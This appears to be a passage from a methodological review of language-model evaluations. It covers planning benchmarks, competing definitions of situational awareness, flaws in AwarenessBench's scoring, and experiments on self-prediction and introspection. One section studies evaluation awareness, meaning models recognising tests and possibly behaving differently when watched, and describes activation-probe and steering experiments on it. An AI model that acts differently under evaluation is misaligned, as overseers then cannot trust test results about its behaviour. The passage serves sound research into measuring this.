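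Scores on action reachability stay near zero, averaging 2.9%. But when almost every model fails a test, it can't show whether one model is slightly better than another.

### Whether the second ability is an effect of format

Models write their own answers in all eight subtasks, but some questions supply more of the answer than others. Validation questions already contain the failing action, while action reachability requires the model to produce one. Structural enumeration might therefore be the ability to produce an answer without being shown any options.

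The result for applicability supports this explanation. Applicability requires the model to find a complete list by itself, and it is harder on structural enumeration (1.06) than reachability or landmarks are, even though it doesn't require looking ahead.

Huang and colleagues compared six subtasks in free-form, yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions. Models gained more from yes-or-no questions on subtasks that were harder on structural enumeration (a rank correlation of .94). They see this as support for their interpretation, since a model given options doesn't have to search. But a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right on average, so subtasks with very low free-form scores will show a large gain from guessing alone. Correcting for guessing lowers the correlation to .54, which is weak evidence with only six subtasks.

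The yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats also give different estimates of how much ability the free-form questions miss. On action reachability, models got about 63% of yes-or-no questions right, where guessing gives 50%, and about 66% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The first result suggests that models can hardly do the task, and the second suggests that they often can. Multiple choice may be easier because some of the four options are obviously possible.

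In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the free-form answers and gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a complete list of the facts that could become true. Its reachability score rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. False information lowered the score by 23 points, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Format alone can't explain the result, because the estimate for structural enumeration rose but the estimate for operational reasoning did not.

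This apparent dissociation has two weaknesses as evidence for two separate abilities. First, the list raised the score by doing part of the task for the model, without changing what the model could do. Second, the benefit was mostly limited to reachability. With the same kind of help, the landmarks score fell from 53.8% to 52.3%, and the action reachability score rose from 6.9% to 10.0%.

A general technique that let the model analyse its failed attempts did better on landmarks (65.4%) and raised the estimates for both abilities. This result contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that structural enumeration depends only on where the enumeration happens.

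ACPBench Hard appears to contain at least two groups of subtasks that respond differently to some kinds of help. The evidence is too weak to conclude that each group reflects one ability, or that operational reasoning, however good, can't make up for poor structural enumeration.

### Larger and newer models

Huang and colleagues tested no model above 27 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial systems, and they acknowledge that larger models might reason differently about structure. Kokel and colleagues' older results suggest that some do. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32% on reachability and 29% on landmarks, while its reasoning model o1-preview scored 66% and 56%. These higher structural scores are only a hint, because the two models differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

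The more recent *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about changing state spaces. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 11.2% of the easy problems and 0.5% of the hard ones at its medium reasoning setting. At its highest setting, it solved 64.8% and 22.2%. Claude Opus 5, however, solved fewer of the hard problems at its highest setting (72.2%) than at its high setting (82.0%). These tasks differ from those in ACPBench Hard, but the results suggest that longer reasoning can sometimes help models explore states.

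Models have also become better at producing whole plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including block problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the new problems, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-3.5 had solved none, even with the meaningful names.

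Gemini 3.1 Pro's strong planning results don't show that it is also good at structural enumeration. In the block problems, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which requires keeping track of each move but hardly any search. The number of problems it solved also varied between domains, from all 45 in one to 15 of 45 in another.

Corrêa and colleagues scored only complete plans, so their results can't show which subtasks improved. An evaluator could test whether planning requires structural enumeration by giving the same models both ACPBench Hard and new planning problems. If it does, models that score low on enumeration should fail the problems that no simple strategy solves, even when their operational reasoning is good.

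### Planning as staff work

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) uses "planning" for a very different activity. It tests mission analysis, an early step in military planning in which staff officers read the orders, intelligence reports and other documents and define the problem. The benchmark has ten invented scenarios, each with ten to twelve documents. A model writes a brief of up to 3,000 words, and another language model grades it against requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all.

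One requirement is to name the governments that have offered help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 included three citations to the paragraph that names them but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so it failed.

The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Models met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, but only 33% of those that required a judgement that no document contained. About 60% of the failures were omissions.

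The grading is less certain than in ACPBench Hard, where a program can check each answer against the rules of the problem. Four military planners graded a sample of 190 items. They reached a majority on 164, and the grading model agreed with the majority on 78% of those. The planners agreed with one another only moderately (average kappa 0.43). No human wrote a brief for comparison, so nobody knows what score a competent officer would get.

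MA-Bench and ACPBench Hard measure different abilities, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. ACPBench Hard gives the model a complete problem, with the initial state, the actions and usually the goal, and asks about steps towards a solution. In mission analysis, the staff has to work out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution.

The available scores fit this view, although few models took comparable tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the conventional planners, came 17th of 20 on MA-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna got almost the same share of MA-Bench items right (51.2% and 50.9%), but on the hard problems in one part of *PetriBench*, Sol scored 92.0% and Luna 64.0% at their highest reasoning settings. The two benchmarks used different reasoning settings, which may explain some of the contrast.

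To check convergent validity properly, evaluators would need to give all 20 models both tests. Even with all 20, a correlation of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .07 to .77, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Until there is better evidence, evaluators should call the constructs "symbolic planning" and "mission analysis", and should not use a score on one to predict performance on the other.

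The two may still share a component. Models often leave things out of their briefs, and on ACPBench Hard they struggle to list every possible action. Both failures could occur because models have difficulty searching thoroughly without a list of options. An evaluator could test this by turning the MA-Bench requirements into multiple-choice questions about the documents. If the models that gain most from the options on one benchmark also gain most on the other, even after a correction for guessing, the shared component would be worth testing separately.

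## Worked example: situational awareness

Planning has a formal definition, but *situational awareness* has several definitions, which overlap so little that two evaluators could each publish a score for it without testing the same thing.

An early definition comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats situation awareness as part of how people make decisions in changing conditions, and attention and working memory as critical limits on it. Endsley's definition, as quoted in *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi et al., 2025), has three levels: perceiving elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A fighter pilot might perceive another aircraft, comprehend that it is hostile, and project that it will turn to attack. Endsley interrupted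 participants in simulated air battles to ask about their position, heading and altitude, and about the enemy.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the term for something else. They mean an AI system's skill at identifying which of its general knowledge concerns the system itself and its context, and at applying that knowledge when it acts. They list three kinds of knowledge:

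- how people will respond to its behaviour, and especially what its supervisors want;
- that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, and how people probably trained it;
- which interface connects it to the world, and where other copies of it might run.

They warn readers not to confuse this skill with awareness in philosophy or psychology. An early version of GPT-4 answered 85% of their questions about topics such as its architecture and training. This result covers only half of their definition, because they are mainly concerned with systems that use such facts unprompted.

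The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, proposed a third division in 2022. He divided what he called "self-awareness" into *self-knowledge*, *introspection* and *self-location*, though he later said he would probably use "situational awareness" for the whole. Self-knowledge means knowing facts about the model, such as who made it. Introspection means knowing some of these facts directly, without inferring them from training data or observation. Self-location means knowing which system one is.

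The fourth definition comes from a benchmark. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats situational awareness as one of four kinds of awareness and limits it to a model's surroundings, excluding people and other AI systems. It puts a model's knowledge of itself in a separate dimension.

| Component | Endsley | Ngo and colleagues | Kokotajlo | AwarenessBench, situational dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
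| Understanding surrounding events | Yes | If they concern the system | If they concern the system | Yes |
| Predicting what comes next | Yes | Yes, mainly people's reactions | Not separately | Only within planning |
| Knowing facts about oneself | Not separately | Yes | Yes (self-knowledge) | No, under self-awareness |
| Direct access to one's own states | No | No | Yes (introspection) | No, closest tests under metacognition |
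| Acting on facts about oneself | Not separately | Yes | Yes (self-location) | No |
| Telling a test from real use | No | As part of the context | Not separately | Yes |

No component has a plain "yes" in every column. The sharpest conflict is over facts about oneself, which Ngo and colleagues treat as central and AwarenessBench excludes from this dimension. *AI Awareness*, which introduced the four kinds of awareness, concedes that it is hard to draw a strict boundary around situational awareness.

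### Knowing which system one is

Self-location is the least familiar of these components. Suppose an airport announcement asks Ms Novak to go to gate 12. Every passenger who hears it learns the same fact, but Ms Novak will act on it only if she knows that she is Ms Novak. Kokotajlo describes self-location in a model as a similar bridge between the model's beliefs about what the system with a certain name will observe or should do and its own predictions and actions. Using "I" correctly is not enough, because a model could treat "I" and its own name as synonyms in every sentence without acting on what it reads about that name.

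To show that the three components are different, Kokotajlo invented three systems that each have two of them and lack the third:

- *OracleBot* has self-knowledge and introspection but no self-location. It has read a great deal about language models, including itself, and about what researchers find when they examine the insides of such models. It predicts those findings better for OracleBot than for other models, because it has developed direct connections to the relevant parts of its own network. But it has no idea that it is OracleBot, so a text about what OracleBot should do has no effect on what it does.
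- *HelperBot* has self-knowledge and self-location but no introspection. It books flights and edits documents. It already knew what a good HelperBot would do when its developers began to train it on such errands, and the training rewarded it for doing exactly that. The errands are so short and simple that it never needed to keep track of its own internal states.
- *GamerFriend* has introspection and self-location but little self-knowledge. It plays video games with people and chats with them. If a player mentions that its makers now reward longer conversations, it immediately becomes more talkative. It can also sense what it is trying to do. But its makers removed facts about neural networks and about their company from its training data, and it does not really understand what a computer is.

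The imaginary systems show only that one component does not logically require another. Real models might still gain or lose all three together. But the logical point still creates a difficulty for definitions that arrange the components as steps. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) defines five progressive levels: recognising oneself as an AI, recognising one's context, understanding one's training, reasoning about the consequences for oneself, and predicting one's own behaviour. GamerFriend might predict its own behaviour well, which would put it at the top level, but it lacks the knowledge of its training that the third level requires, so a separate score for each component would describe it better than a single level.

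Kokotajlo also suggested a test for self-location. Suppose a company announces that, in its next model's training data, it will replace personal details with a "redacted" label for anyone who asks. A man says in an online forum that he has asked. The evaluator then has the model continue a sentence in which this man is about to say where he lives. If the model predicts the redaction label much more strongly after reading the forum than before, it has applied a fact about the company's next model to its own predictions. As a control, other people in the forum say that they asked every company except this one. The model should not predict the label for them. If it does, it may have learned only that privacy requests are followed by redaction.

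### What AwarenessBench tests

AwarenessBench uses the broadest of the four definitions. It divides awareness into four dimensions and 15 functions and contains 14,381 items.

| Dimension | Function | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Meta-monitoring | List the conditions it used to solve a problem | 200 |
| | Meta-evaluation | State its confidence in an answer | 2,265 |
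| | Meta-reporting | Rate itself on a questionnaire about thinking | 18 |
| Self-awareness | Knowledge boundary | Say whether it can answer a question | 4,530 |
| | Minimal self | Recognise what an AI can't do or experience | 1,456 |
| | Self-recognition | Identify its own writing | 1,200 |
| | Self-image | Give the same answers about its favourite things | 520 |
| Social awareness | Theory of mind | Work out what characters believe | 156 |
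| | Pragmatic reasoning | Work out what a speaker implies | 240 |
| | Cultural norms | Judge behaviour by the customs of a country | 150 |
| | Social cues | Infer people's feelings, needs and motives | 127 |
| Situational awareness | Causal inference | Identify causes and effects in a text | 364 |
| | Misuse understanding | Choose a suitable response to a harmful request | 150 |
| | Dynamic planning | Choose the right plan for moving blocks | 1,805 |
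| | Stage judgement | Say whether a text comes from training, testing or real use | 1,200 |

The total counts repeated runs of the same question. For instance, the 520 self-image items are 52 questions, each asked ten times. Counting each question once per function leaves 7,424.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025. The overall scores, each the average of a model's four dimension scores, ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top.

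They also tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers on 153 of the questions. On this subset, the best model scored 66.8, the engineers 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The median model scored 57.9.

The best model's lead of 0.1 points over the engineers is too small to be meaningful. Each social function has only ten questions in the subset, so one more correct answer on one of these functions raises a model's overall score by about 0.6 points.

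Some of the human scores were also assigned rather than measured. Three people in a pilot answered every question on self-recognition and misuse understanding correctly, so Li and colleagues left both out of the human test and gave all human groups 100% on them. They dropped minimal self and self-image from the comparison because those tasks don't transfer to people. If the engineers had scored 95% on the two unmeasured functions, their total would be almost a point lower. The assigned scores matter most for self-awareness, where they make up half of the human result. Li and colleagues report that even the lowest human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, a figure that depends heavily on the assumed 100%.

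Li and colleagues also made the benchmark harder for models, but not necessarily for people. For the four social functions and causal inference, they removed every question that three particular models had all answered correctly. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, is among the 18 models in the results.

Stage judgement raises a different problem, because people have no training or deployment stage. A person answering these questions draws on knowledge of how companies develop language models, while a model may be showing that it can recognise its own circumstances. The test therefore lacks *measurement invariance*, meaning that it does not measure the same thing in both populations. Li and colleagues report that stage judgement was the only function on which the median model beat people. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% on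 social awareness as a whole.

### Blocks, electric cars and ice cream

Whether AwarenessBench measures situational awareness depends on what counts as a situation. One causal inference question asks what extra registration fees for electric cars lead to, and the best answer is that they may put buyers off. In the planning questions, the model chooses which of several sequences of moves for a set of blocks reaches the goal. Both fit a broad reading of Endsley's definition, which includes comprehension and projection. But neither requires the model to know anything about its own situation, and the blocks are not part of its surroundings.

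Stage judgement is the only function clearly about the model's own circumstances, though misuse understanding is borderline. A model that guessed at random on stage judgement but answered everything else perfectly would still score about 82 for situational awareness. A reader using Ngo and colleagues' definition would badly misunderstand that score.

The self-image test has a similar problem. Its questions come from a collection of security questions like those websites use to verify users. One asks for the model's favourite ice cream flavour. The model answers each question ten times in separate sessions, and its score is calculated by squaring each different answer's share of the ten and adding the squares. Ten answers of "vanilla" give 1, five of "vanilla" and five of "chocolate" give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten different flavours give 0.1.

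Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a stable self-concept, but a model that always names the most popular flavour would get the same score without any concept of itself. The score also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the generated text is. Li and colleagues set it to 0.7 for models that don't reason before answering. At 0, the same models would give nearly identical answers every time and appear to have a much more stable self-concept.

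Two more functions reward things other than awareness. In meta-reporting, a model rates how well statements about good self-management describe it, and higher ratings raise its score, so a high score could reflect either insight or boasting. In knowledge boundary, a model gets credit when it says it can answer a question and gets it right, or says it can't and gets it wrong. A model that always says it can answer therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. If two such models got 60% and 30% of the questions right, they would score 60 and 30, although neither has shown any knowledge of its limits.

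### Whether awareness is a distinct capability

Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that awareness is a distinct capability, because progress in language modelling or reasoning does not necessarily improve it. As evidence, they compare models' overall awareness scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings and their results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult reasoning questions. Models with similar results on these two measures can differ in awareness. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same Arena rating but reportedly differ by 24.2 on awareness.

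That can't be a difference in points, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.2 and no model scored below 45.8, so the gap is at most 18.4. Perhaps 24.2 is a percentage. In any case, Li and colleagues picked this pair from the 153 possible pairs among 18 models because its gap was the largest. Even when two tests correlate strongly, some models will differ noticeably on one and not on the other. In the body of the paper, they claim only that awareness is "imperfectly correlated with standard metrics", which would be true of almost any two tests, if only because of measurement error.

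The parts of a distinct capability should also correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other things. In AwarenessBench, the correlations between functions range from −.70 to .91, and meta-monitoring, meta-reporting and self-image correlate negatively with most of the others. The appendix also lists each model's dimension scores, apparently for only the 11 functions that people took, which leaves knowledge boundary as the only test of self-awareness. The correlations between the dimensions, calculated from those scores, are:

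| | Metacognition | Self-awareness | Social awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | .15 | | |
| Social awareness | .29 | .74 | |
| Situational awareness | .31 | .45 | .61 |

With 18 models, these figures are rough. Still, metacognition has little in common with the rest, so the overall score seems to combine at least two things. An average of loosely related abilities will differ from any single benchmark, but this doesn't make the average an ability. (How to combine component scores is a question for a later section.)

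The situational dimension may also depend heavily on ordinary reasoning. In the same appendix, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 68.5 on it and the chat version scored 51.3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 69.9, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.3. Block puzzles could produce such gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. It scored slightly lower with its thinking mode on (40.5) than off (44.1).

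The same doubt applies to one of the sources of AwarenessBench, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which supplied the material for minimal self, self-recognition and stage judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that scores on this dataset correlate moderately with MMLU, a general benchmark, and that this raises the question of whether it measures situational awareness specifically. Testing one function at a time would be a better check of distinctness. If stage judgement, for example, still correlated with other tests of a model's knowledge of its circumstances after controlling for general ability, the case for a separate component would be much stronger.

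### Evaluation awareness

Stage judgement is close to a narrower component, *evaluation awareness*, which is whether a model notices that it is being tested. Evaluators have a practical reason to measure this, because if a model behaves differently when it notices a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

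Evaluation awareness has three parts: telling a test from real use, saying so, and acting on it. A model might do the first without the others. Stage judgement tests only the first part, and it does so by asking the model directly, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have considered whether it was being tested if no one had asked.

Heidari and colleagues measured the first two parts in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. For the first, they looked for a signal in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each layer of the network, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations, which gave a direction, *v*. They scored any new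 prompt *x* as

s(x) = a(x) · v

where a(x) contains the activations at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word). A high score means that the prompt looks like real use to the model, and a low score means that it looks like a test.

The researchers then checked whether these scores separated 100 real conversations from 100 questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They repeated this with ten different samples. In every model's best layer, the probability that a random real conversation scored higher than a random test question was above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Random directions did not separate the two groups in the same way.

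This is weaker evidence of recognition than it sounds. The best of many layers will look good partly through luck, and some layers scored worse than chance. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. A stricter check would present the same request once as a test and once as a real message.

For the second part, each model answered 1,000 MASK questions three times. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored how much awareness of being tested the answers showed, from 0 (none) through 1 (weak or ambiguous) and 2 (explicit) to 3 (strategic adaptation), with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

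| Model | Answers scored 1 to 3 | Answers scored 2 or 3 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.17% | .39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.10% | .39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.20% | .31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.13% | .41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.10% | .20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07% | .07 |

Very few answers included a statement that the model was being tested. Olmo3-7B produced the most clear cases, with six in 3,000 answers.

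Heidari and colleagues also found almost no link between the two measurements. The rank correlation between a prompt's score and the judge's score stayed below .19 in every layer of every model, and most of the peak correlations were no higher than those for random directions. They conclude that what a model represents internally diverges from what it says.

The data can't fully support that conclusion, because almost all the judge's scores are 0. The last column of the table roughly estimates what the correlation would be if the prompts with the most test-like activations had been exactly the ones that produced a remark. Even then, it would be only about .07 for Nemotron3-49B. All 1,000 prompts also came from a benchmark, so the comparison shows whether models comment more on the most test-like questions, but not whether they comment more in tests than in real use.

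An intervention gives better evidence that the two parts are connected. In four of the models, Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side while the model was writing. This raised the average judge score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The push may have done more than change how the model represented its situation. The prompts that defined the direction mention an evaluator, so the push could also have made that topic more likely to come up. Strong pushes also damaged the output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote nothing.

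This study barely measures the third part, acting on it. A score of 3 comes closest, but it records a judge's inference from a single answer, without an answer from real use to compare. An evaluator would need to give a model the same requests in a test and in real use. Suppose the model refuses 96% of harmful requests when they appear as benchmark questions and 84% when they appear as customers' messages. Awareness of the test could explain the difference, but so could the benchmark's wording, if it makes the harm more obvious. To separate the two, the evaluator can keep the formal wording and remove only the signs of a test. Those signs caused the difference if refusals then fall to about 84%, and the wording caused it if they stay near 96%.

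## Worked example: self-modelling and introspection

AwarenessBench keeps a model's knowledge of itself out of situational awareness, but evaluators still have to test it somewhere. *Self-modelling* covers everything a system can report or predict about itself. *Introspection* is narrower, because the report has to come from the system's own internal states and not from something it has read. The experiments on language models are easier to compare under five components than under the divisions of Kokotajlo or of Burnell and colleagues:

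| Component | What counts as success | A cheaper process with the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts about oneself | Right answers about one's maker, design or habits | Repeating a statement from the training text or the prompt |
| Calibrated confidence | Confidence that matches accuracy | Judging how hard the question would be for anyone |
| Prediction of one's own behaviour | Right forecasts of one's own output | Giving the most common answer, or predicting what any similar model would do |
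| Detection of current internal states | Reports that change when an experimenter changes the state | Reading one's own output, or noticing that something is unusual |
| Control of internal states | A change in one's activations in the required direction | Planning or writing text that has this change as a side effect |

### Stored facts and confidence

To succeed on stored facts, a model only needs to recall its training text. This recall is a problem only if an evaluator treats a correct answer as evidence of introspection. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o stating that it is GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably put in its training data or prompt.

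A model can also acquire facts about itself without reading them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or holidays. Each person was assigned random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, and the training examples showed the choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the models then stated how much each feature mattered. Their statements correlated .54 and .50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the training may have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves. In that case, the models would have recalled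 a fact about themselves rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

Confidence is harder to test because general knowledge helps so much. The usual score for calibration sorts *N* answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*:

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A model could get a low error without consulting its own states. Obscure questions are hard for everybody, so it could rate each question by how obscure it looks, or by whether a name in it is familiar. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mentions earlier work on one model in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it.

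Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid relying on self-report or surface cues by using a game adapted from animal experiments. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers 50 questions alongside a simulated teammate and learns how often the teammate is right. It then chooses whether to answer or delegate each new question, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already recorded how the model answers the same questions outside the game. A model with a useful internal signal should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

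Ackerman tested 17 models and removed the part of the correlation that the question's visible features and general difficulty could explain. The strongest remaining correlations were about .3 to .5, so they explained at most about a quarter of the variation, and they differed between sets of questions. The models also relied heavily on surface cues. An appendix to the 2025 version of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* compares the game with ordinary self-report. In most cases, the models' decisions to delegate followed a likely correlate of internal confidence more closely than their stated confidence did. This is a good reason to use the game, but Ackerman can't exclude the possibility that training taught the models which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, in which case delegating would be another use of stored facts.

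### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A system has *privileged access* if it has information about its own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. To test for this, an evaluator gives two models the same evidence about the first model and checks whether the first predicts its own behaviour better than the second does.

Binder and colleagues recorded how Llama 70B answered a large number of prompts. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on hypothetical questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They asked about a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself just by answering the prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, so it should have predicted Llama's behaviour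 at least as well if Llama had relied only on patterns in the examples. On new kinds of prompt, and without step-by-step reasoning, Llama's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

Other pairs of models showed the same kind of advantage. Before the training, however, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy about itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. In another experiment, the researchers changed a trained model's behaviour without new examples of self-prediction, and its predictions followed the new behaviour. But models failed when the property they were predicting depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't help them with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

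Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might succeed by *self-simulation*, which means working out internally what they would answer and then reporting the second character of that answer. No outsider can do this in the same way, so self-simulation involves privileged access. But the model only has to start on the task and report a different part of the result, which doesn't require it to observe anything about its own processing.

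Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage. Like Hu and Frank, they compared the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, with its answers to questions about them. The direct measure of its preference is the difference in log probability:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, is the same difference for the two possible answers to a question such as which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access to its knowledge of language, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than any other model's ΔDirect. This should hold even against a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random start.

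The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. For grammar, they analysed 294 pairs of sentences on which the models did not all agree. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities statistically significantly better than they matched those of its near-twins or other models in the same family. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access in word prediction either.

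These results suggest another explanation for the 17-point advantage. Llama may have learned to predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did just because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. Another model very similar to Llama might have done equally well.

But the two studies tested different components. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour after being trained to do so. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether a model's answers about English reflect its internal probabilities, which is closer to detecting an internal state, but their questions don't mention the model. A model could answer them from what it has read about grammar and still be able to predict its own output. The negative result therefore doesn't refute the positive one, though it does show that the positive one lacks a control. An evaluator could add it by training the model and a nearly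 identical one on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then checking whether the first model still predicts that behaviour better.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the test should be. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" conception, on which a self-report must draw on the model's internal activity at that moment to give insight into how the model works. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this standard is too easy to meet. They require a process that is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

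Their example is a model that writes a sentence and then estimates its own temperature setting. Models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and those asked to write a "factual" one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was (summarised in Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026, *In-Context Neurofeedback*). Another model that read the same text estimated the temperature just as well. The stricter definition is more useful for evaluators, because they don't need a model's self-report if an easy outside check is equally reliable.

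### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models that had no training in self-prediction. Their battery, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- *K-th word*: the model predicts a particular word, up to the tenth, of its response to a prompt.
- *Ethical dilemmas*: it predicts which of two actions it would choose after reasoning step by step.
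- *Prompt reconstruction*: it sees one of its responses and picks the question that produced it from five similar ones.
- *Heads Up*: it gets ten clues that another copy of itself wrote and guesses the secret word.

The models may not reason step by step when they predict. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). However, unlike GPT-4o in the Llama experiment, the other models had no examples of the target model's behaviour to learn from. Naphade and colleagues also did not control for similarity between models, so the result may show only that every model resembles itself.

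They also report that GPT-5.2's predictions matched its decisions in the dilemmas better than its choices without reasoning did. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far one set of probabilities is from another and heavily penalises confident errors. If a model chooses action A 70% of the time after reasoning, a quick answer that gives A 99% has a divergence of 0.78, while a prediction of 50% has a divergence of 0.08. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging, even if its prediction contained no information about its later decision.

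Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests self-prediction without asking for a prediction. The model sees a question it answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and has to choose a different one, so it needs to work out what it said to avoid repeating it. As a baseline, Ackerman tells the model that its answer was lost, which gives it no reason to change. Models could also change their answers without working out what they said, by choosing at random, picking something implausible or becoming more erratic, and Ackerman checked for each. Of the 12 models in the published summary, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

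A model can pass by answering the question again internally and then choosing something else, which would be self-simulation. The game also compares a model only with itself. An outsider might guess the tempting wrong answer equally well, so success isn't evidence of privileged access.

### Detecting an injected concept

Testing whether a model can detect its current internal states requires knowing what those states are, so Lindsey put a known state into the model. He found the activation pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

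A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the word, and wrote coherently. Another language model graded the trials. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models (the versions that Anthropic releases) never reported an injected thought. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often gave false alarms. Models trained only to predict text succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

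Lindsey wants a report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because of its training is accurate, but the description isn't grounded.
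- *Internality*: the influence of the state on the description doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread, and concludes that it must be thinking about bread, doesn't meet this criterion.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model internally registers that it is in the state before reporting it. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have followed the push.

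The successful trials provide good evidence for the first three criteria. Changing the activations changed the reports, and the model reported the detection before it had written anything from which it could infer the concept. The evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. To answer "yes", the model has to turn the state into a judgement that something is there, which takes more than repeating the concept.

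Several controls exclude simpler explanations. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to claim a detection just to get a chance to mention the word. When Lindsey invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But the ability depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness.

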